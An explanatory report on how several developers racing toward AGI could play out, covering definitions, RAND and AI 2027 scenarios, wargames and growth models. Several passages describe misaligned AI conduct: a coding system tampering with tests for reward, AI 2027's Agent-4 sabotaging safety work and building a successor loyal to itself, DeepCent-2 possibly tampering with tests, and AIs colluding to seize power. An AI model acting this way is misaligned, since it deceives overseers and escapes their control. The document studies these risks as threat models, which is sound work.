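# Artificial general intelligence built by several developers: how it could transform the world and how their competition could play out

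## What AGI is and who is trying to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in almost every field. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AGI. With several developers, one could get far ahead of the others, or a few could reach AGI at about the same time and then have to coexist.

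A superintelligent system would be superhuman in almost every field. During testing, the newest Claude model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No human works at that speed, but being superhuman at one kind of task doesn't make a system superintelligent. Whether it makes a system an AGI depends on whose definition you use.

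### Why the definitions differ

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, so it need not do physical work such as plumbing. They find it plausible that AGI in this sense will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.

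Other definitions measure mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and uses tests that psychologists give to people. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Those scores are now out of date, but they show how definitions can disagree. An AI that did most office work by rereading its own notes each morning, because it remembered nothing from the day before, would pass RAND's test and fail this one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that, since they set out to define human-level AI and leave economic measures to others.

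A few definitions are based on AGI's consequences rather than its abilities. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two: $100 billion in profits, and world economic growth of 10% a year. The guide also quotes an early definition that already included military uses. It comes from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and required AGI to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

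All of these have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard because human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the psychological approach never settles whether a system qualifies by performing well when prompted or must also act on its own initiative. The distinction matters a lot for competition between developers, because an AI that answers questions helps a laboratory's staff, while one that runs months-long projects by itself can replace them.

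The definition of AGI has also mattered financially. For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. The charter's phrase was too vague for a contract, and a 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies handed the judgement to an independent expert panel, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can judge without first agreeing on what AGI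 is.

It is probably a mistake to wait for one recognisable moment when AGI arrives. *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a meeting of policymakers and experts who broadly agreed that the risks build up as systems gain abilities and don't depend on a single milestone. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, which would leave rival governments unsure who has it.

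### One winner or several

In this field, a unipolar world is one in which a single actor holds overwhelming power through AI. For example, a company's AI might run most of the world's industry and be able to break into any network that a government might use against the company. In a multipolar world, several actors stay strong enough to check each other. This could happen if American and Chinese developers reach AGI within months of one another and neither country can dictate to the other.

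The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two further terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The United States came close to having one in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later. A state whose AI could disable every rival's nuclear forces before anyone fired back would have a decisive strategic advantage. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A conqueror could create one, but so could a treaty, if every country obeyed a body with the power to stop anyone from training dangerous AI.

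The claim that being first to AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage needs an argument. CNAS holds that AGI would not automatically give the United States or China dominance. To turn AGI into wealth and military strength, a state would still need it to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this could sometimes fail.

All of this assumes that whoever builds an AGI controls it. They might not if the AGI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen without malice or an obvious blunder, because developers shape a model largely by rewarding behaviour they like, and the model learns whatever earned the reward. For example, a company that wants working code might reward a programming system each time its code passes a set of tests. The system may learn to tamper with the tests instead, and it would earn the same reward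 until somebody checked. This is a nuisance in a weak system. An AGI that ran major corporate, military or government functions would have power and resources to misuse, as METR points out. A developer could then be the first to build AGI but lose the resulting power to the AI itself.

### Where the question came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument covers only one machine and its successors, not what everyone else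 is doing in the meantime.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that side of it in blog posts in late 2008, which they later collected as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

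Hanson's own test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong head start, the team took over nothing, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this view of progress as a chain of inventions, from gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each step gives many people something to build on.

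Yudkowsky thought that minds were different from Engelbart's computer mouse and hypertext. In his view, intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture depends mostly on deep insights, which one small team could have. Past a certain point, an AI can improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky put the most weight on this recursion, and believed it explained why human brains took over the planet when Engelbart's team did not. He thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI whose values drift while it improves itself and then become permanently fixed, which would be a bad outcome.

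Hanson replied that there was "just not much there". He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week would need to become more capable by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. He argued that a model of two things that speed each other up can show infinite growth if it ignores diminishing returns, but that real economies have dozens of such loops running at once, which usually add up to steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky didn't accept the one-week timescale. He said that it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the self-improvement phase took two years. Hanson said that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

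That last exchange is closer to the central question than the arithmetic is, because even a fairly slow explosion could leave one project ahead if it kept its improvements to itself, while a fast one might not if they leaked. Hanson had listed conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make the next one easier. It shrinks when information leaks, technical standards are shared and firms need each other's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added recursion to it, but they disagreed about how far each condition would apply to AI.

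Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that whether one project or several reach superintelligence depends largely on how long it takes to get there from human-level AI. If the transition takes days or weeks, two independent projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, and the leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it takes many years, others have time to catch up, and several could complete it together. Bostrom gave more of the book to the single-winner case, but devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes. He warned that competition among many AIs could go badly for humans in different ways, and might still end in a singleton later.

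### The field in December 2026

No developer has a clear lead so far. Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable models of their time, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, calls it a three-lab race. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison from late November, counts only Anthropic and OpenAI as contenders and values each at well over a trillion dollars. Which company is ahead depends on the month and the test. In October, Benaich ranked Anthropic first on an index of standardised tests and Google first on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported that Google led both by the first week of November, with Anthropic one point behind on the tests. Souissi also found that OpenAI's current GPT-6 family does better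 on standardised tests than in people's votes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

Meta is close behind. Its Muse Wonder model ranked fourth on Arena, below three Google models, in the week of November 16 to 22, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena records what users like, which is only a loose measure of ability. Elon Musk's company xAI has also said it intends to build AGI.

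The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and DeepSeek, and their best models are some months behind the American ones. The highest-placed Chinese model on Arena that week, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, as a 1.56-terabyte download. Once people have downloaded a model, no one can recall the copies. It is less clear how many people in China are aiming at AGI itself. DeepSeek has said that it is aiming at AGI, but CNAS concludes that although AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never.

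Public rankings also understate the leaders' progress, because the leaders have stronger models they haven't released. Some of these models are already being used to develop their successors. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still set the tasks and supervise.

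A small outside team from METR checked this effect at one company, Anthropic, spending 11 weeks between August and October examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, the pace is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier research may not speed up as much. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The loop Good described seems to have started, slowly and with people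 still involved, at a pace far from the one-week scenario that Hanson found so implausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

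## Scenarios in which a few actors build AGI

No earlier technology closely resembles AGI, so people who study its consequences often write scenarios, or stories about how the future could go. They must decide how many developers reach AGI, how fast AI improves, who controls it and who ends up better off. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) contains eight short scenarios that vary the number of developers and the winner but mostly leave the speed vague. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a single, almost month-by-month story with two endings, in which AI improves so fast that a two-month lead is enormously valuable. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, varies both the speed and the number of developers. All three begin with companies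 and governments much like today's, unlike Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy of copied human minds.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues arrange their scenarios in a grid. One axis is how centralised development is, with either a single actor leading or several racing closely together. The other is the outcome, defined from an American point of view. AGI can strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or something can stop its development first.

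| Scenario | Developers | Main assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | AGI helps defenders as much as attackers; allies keep advanced chips from rivals | The US and its allies gain power |
| Cold War 2 | Several, chiefly in the US and China | AGI stays expensive, and both countries build it | The US loses its edge, and the risk of war grows |
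| The Wild Frontier | Many, including nonstate groups | AGI becomes cheap, and models spread | States lose power amid accidents and attacks |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | An AI accident frightens governments into a treaty | Development slows, but the US and China both cheat |
| The New ’90s | One country, the US | AI favours attackers, so Washington takes control; rivals trail by over a year | The US dominates |
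| Authoritarian Advantage | One country, China | AGI suits surveillance and central control | China's influence spreads while the US struggles with unrest |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | Safeguards fail, and AGIs work together | A coalition of AGIs holds power |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader, the US | China fears falling behind permanently | China turns to military threats, perhaps over Taiwan |

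The scenarios don't fit the grid perfectly. The Corked Bottle is in the column where development halts, yet both superpowers secretly continue it. The AGI Coup counts as centralised even though several companies are racing. Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that the axes affect each other. Cheap training makes it harder for one country to stay ahead, for example, while export controls on chips can reduce the number of developers. They considered a further outcome in which the United States and China both gain power over everyone else. They folded it into the first two columns because they expected one side to gain more, though it may be the outcome that matters most for other countries.

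The grid is most useful for comparing scenarios that differ in one important assumption. Cold War 2 becomes the Wild Frontier if AGI becomes cheap to build. The coalition of democracies becomes the New ’90s if AI turns out to be much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, because the United States then has a reason to keep the technology to itself. Even the coalition scenario assumes that leading in AI brings geopolitical power, and Pavel and colleagues aren't sure that it does, because a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit.

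This way of reading the scenarios comes from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for military planners. The planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, then looks for signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption failing. For example, an American official counting on the New ’90s would watch how long foreign developers take to match American models. The scenario assumes an American lead of more than a year, and that assumption would be false if the best Chinese models were still only months behind when AGI arrived.

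The team drafted scenarios from existing literature, then showed this first, smaller set to 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, in interviews. The interviewees repeatedly said that centralisation would shape the outcome, and the team used their answers to revise the set. Because most of them were AI experts, the final scenarios may focus too much on technology and too little on politics. The team also chose scenarios for their impact over their likelihood, so the number that favour the United States, two of eight, doesn't indicate how likely such an outcome is.

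### The story of *AI 2027*

The leading American company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, whose American competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, hoping to start an intelligence explosion. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so in mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, by copying small pieces of it from about 25 servers in under two hours.

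OpenBrain's lead survives the theft. In March, Agent-3 becomes a better coder than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. By September, its newest model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent is two months behind, which at that speed is equivalent to more than eight years of ordinary research, unless progress hits a limit first. OpenBrain is therefore very reluctant to pause.

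Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part of it rewarded honesty. Where answers were hard to check, training rewarded claims that looked honest, whether or not they were. Agent-4 therefore develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds only circumstantial evidence of this. For instance, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when the team disrupts it with random noise, which suggests that it may have been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work.

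The plot depends heavily on a technical guess that models from Agent-3 onwards will reason in long strings of numbers that humans can't read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

In October 2027 somebody leaks the safety team's memo, and the government joins OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee. The story then splits according to whether the committee keeps using Agent-4 or returns to a weaker, safer model and risks losing the lead to DeepCent.

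In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. China, now three months behind and frightened by its researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. Officials give Agent-5 more authority each time its advice works, so it never needs to seize power by force. Each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both governments hand their AIs industrial zones full of robots. A single AI later replaces both, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

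In the slowdown ending, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to models whose written reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it develops. By April 2028 they have Safer-4, a superintelligence that is loyal to the committee, though they can't be certain of this because AIs wrote most of the tests. China's equivalent, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. American diplomats warn Beijing, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick, and tests on their own computers find nothing wrong, possibly because DeepCent-2 tampered with them.

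### The bargain between the AIs

In both endings, the two countries' AIs agree on a treaty. Because they don't trust each other, they jointly design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce it. In the slowdown version, they also design chips that can run only this AI. Each country gradually replaces its old chips with these, at the same rate as the other, while inspectors check. The plan doesn't require finding every hidden datacentre, because once most of the chips on both sides are running Consensus-1, a country that broke the treaty would have to overcome its own infrastructure before it could attack its rival.

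The AIs use this mechanism for very different agreements in the two endings. In the race ending, neither AI cares about people, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 secretly divide up the resources of space. Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 abandons the Chinese government in exchange for the rest. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. Around 2030, a bloodless coup topples the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government under American control.

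The mechanism is clever, but it only works if the designers can make an AI reliably obey a treaty. The authors say this is impossible today and would become easy once somebody had solved alignment for superintelligence, so governments would have to get through the most dangerous years without this mechanism. Although the story has several competing developers, both versions end in a singleton. Even in the better one, a very small group controls the AI, and voters have to hope that it behaves well.

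The scenario recommends neither ending. In July 2026 the team that wrote it called for an international deal to avoid the race, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under their plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would build more powerful AI over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Steven Veld, AI Futures Project) is a variant with more American developers. One of them, NeuroMorph, withdraws a product after an incident in an intensive care unit. Its safety team then finds that the model still cheats on tasks and has mostly become harder to catch. More developers therefore create more chances for a visible failure, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the underlying problem. This story also leads to a treaty AI called Consensus-1. A reader discussing the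 scenario describes terms that cap one AI at 25% of the resources of space and another at 50%, leaving the rest for humans to distribute.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence that December. They were less certain of the date than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also found it plausible that the progress described for 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

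In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. If the scenario's timeline is stretched to match, the superhuman coder would arrive around spring 2028.

Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In July 2025 they moved their median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. They have since switched to a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder. It arrives when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By mid-2026 their timelines had shortened slightly again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that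 better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

An outside scorecard from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), judged that 27 of 53 predictions in *AI 2027* were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four were behind, and the rest were just emerging or not yet testable. This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers the easier predictions. *AI 2027* based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power and test scores, and it warns that its later predictions are much less grounded.

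The story's account of research speed looks fairly accurate so far. In it, Agent-1 can roughly double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, although it is uncertain and measures something slightly different.

The competition has turned out differently than in AI 2027. No American company has anything like OpenBrain's lead, and two are each worth more than $1 trillion, a valuation that only OpenBrain reaches in the scenario. China's main developers are still separate companies, whereas in the scenario they are sharing research by now. These differences could matter more than a one-year delay. The Oversight Committee has a real choice about whether to slow down only because one American project is clearly ahead. If three companies were level, a pause by one would not slow the others.

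Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. A two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as unsettled and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. According to the scorecard, this error undermines the essay's geopolitical argument more than people realise.

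### When progress is slower or companies keep control

CFG built five scenarios around whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each has two endings, and together they range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

Plateau is the slowest scenario. Developers run out of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In 2027 the top company bets on one last, enormous training run. If it fails, investors pull out, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and useful tool that nobody expects to transform the world. If it succeeds, a rival publishes an open model of similar ability within months. Others remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the European Union and China then pass matching laws against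 publishing the largest models. Wide access to AI can therefore become dangerous even without explosive progress.

In this scenario, CFG expected progress to have largely levelled off by late 2026, but it has not. It could still level off later.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, companies gain power. AI agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and progress depends on access to computing power. After a series of crises over faked videos, the United States moves to restrict open models, which strengthens a few dominant firms. In one ending, digital workers bring growth but leave human labour behind, and in the other, governments can no longer challenge the firms. Neither RAND nor *AI 2027* explores in much depth the possibility of firms too powerful for governments to challenge. Washington controls AI development in RAND's New ’90s scenario, and officials in *AI 2027* share control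 of OpenBrain before its AI becomes superintelligent. A company that governments already depended on might be able to refuse such control.

### What people did in simulated crises

RAND also runs a series of exercises called the Day After AGI, in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. First, participants hear from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help.

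Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often supported more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposals went further, such as giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed most about what being first to build AGI would bring. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' estimates of how much time was left also depended on what they meant by AGI, so disagreement over definitions could affect decisions in a real crisis.

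Six runs of an exercise with an invented crisis show that people with the same briefing can recommend nearly opposite policies because they hold different beliefs about questions the briefing doesn't settle. Participants therefore wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real and would last. With so few runs and an invented crisis, the exercise can't show what a real government would do.

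Other exercises in the series deal with different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants in those ten exercises included senior officials. RAND's Rich Girven says the aim of the series is preparedness, not prediction.

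### What scenarios can and can't tell us

A scenario can expose an assumption that people didn't know they were making. For example, a policy of beating China to AGI assumes that the winner will control what it builds. A story in which the winner loses control makes this assumption much easier to notice than a strategy paper does. Scenarios also suggest warning signs. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so the public's knowledge of what AI can do falls months behind. The gap between real companies' released and unreleased models is therefore worth watching.

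Scenarios can't show how likely any of this is. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work out a specific story, even an unlikely one. If each step in a ten-step story has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more likely, but readers tend to feel that it does because the details make the story easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. A reader of *AI 2027* may think that a stolen model, a whistleblower and a misaligned AI are together more likely than a misaligned AI, which is impossible because every case with all three includes a misaligned AI.

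Refusing to imagine specific scenarios can also mislead planners. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a foreword to a study of Pearl Harbor that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A vivid scenario helps them avoid this mistake, as long as they don't treat it as a forecast. But stories need turning points, such as the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*. The real choice between racing and slowing down might never come to a vote, and could instead consist of hundreds of smaller decisions about what to test, what to release and how much to trust an AI's work.

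## How AGI could speed up research and economic growth

A story such as *AI 2027* can simply assume that AI progress will become extremely fast. The arguments for expecting this come mostly from growth economics and cover the whole economy as well as AI research. Proponents often compare AGI with the Industrial Revolution, when some economies that had grown slowly for centuries began to grow much faster. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* makes the same comparison, although it calls AI's future impact uncertain.

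### Why growth might accelerate

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but extra wealth doesn't bring extra workers, because raising and training a worker takes about twenty years and richer families tend to have fewer children. If a country doubles its factories while its workforce stays the same, many of the new machines will have nobody to run them.

With AGI, a company that wanted a thousand more engineers could buy chips and electricity and run a thousand more copies of its AI. The copies could earn the money for more chips, and they could also do research that improved chips and software, so that the next thousand copies cost less. Growth in output would therefore fund more labour, which would produce further output and ideas. Physical work could follow the same pattern once robots were good enough.

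A loop like this may have operated for most of human history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the world to feed more people. The loop broke when people in rich societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AGI could restore it, because extra income would again lead to more labour, this time from AI systems.

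### An equation for ideas

Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote this as an equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and represents easy ideas running out. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model can't keep growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past century to a rising number of researchers.

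Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Doubling A means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Automation would still speed up AI research at first, but the speedup would fade.

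Empirical studies often combine the two exponents into one number, λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. Ord points out that the model describes a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but never smarter. Real AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter, so the model may understate what would happen.

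### What hyperbolic growth looks like

The simplest version for a whole economy makes the growth rate proportional to the economy's size, as Kremer found for population. If Y is output, then dY/dt = kY², and the solution is:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start and k is the strength of the feedback. An economy with Y0 = 1 and k = 0.03 starts out growing at 3% a year, like a fairly healthy economy today. At year 30 the bottom of the fraction is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, so output is ten times its starting level and is growing at 30% a year.

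| Year | Steady 3% growth | Hyperbolic formula | Same feedback, once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 33 | 2.7 | 100 | 12.3 |

Four months after year 33, the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the formula gives infinite output. No real economy can produce that, so the formula must fail before then, almost certainly before year 33. In the formula, output quadruples between years 32 and 33, which would require an economy to quadruple its mines and power stations in less time than it takes to build one. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a model like this all the way to infinity. Such a model could still describe part of the curve well, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

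The table's last column applies the same feedback in yearly steps. Output passes 100 in year 37 and keeps climbing extremely fast, but it is finite on every date. This is central to Ord's argument. AI improves in steps because researchers who invent a better training method don't benefit from it until they have trained a new model. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit before any given date, so growth can't become infinite however much each step adds.

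In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. This requires the time per doubling to fall towards zero, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could train a model or build a chip factory in almost no time.

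Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would climb from its human pace while AI shortened the generation time, continue for a while at a much higher but constant percentage rate, and finally level off near some limit. Someone living through it couldn't easily tell how far it would go, because monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be consistent with either the approach to a singularity or a slower kind of acceleration. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would be a more useful warning sign than growth rates. The process could still be dangerous without continued acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, developers would still get a decade of progress every year.

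### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could improve itself in several ways, and each round of improvement would take much longer in some than in others. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They measure the room for improvement in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency.

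| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy collected on Earth |

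They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, at companies that don't build AI, and chip production needs advanced robots. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three, because the feedback loops would add to one another. These rough judgements leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

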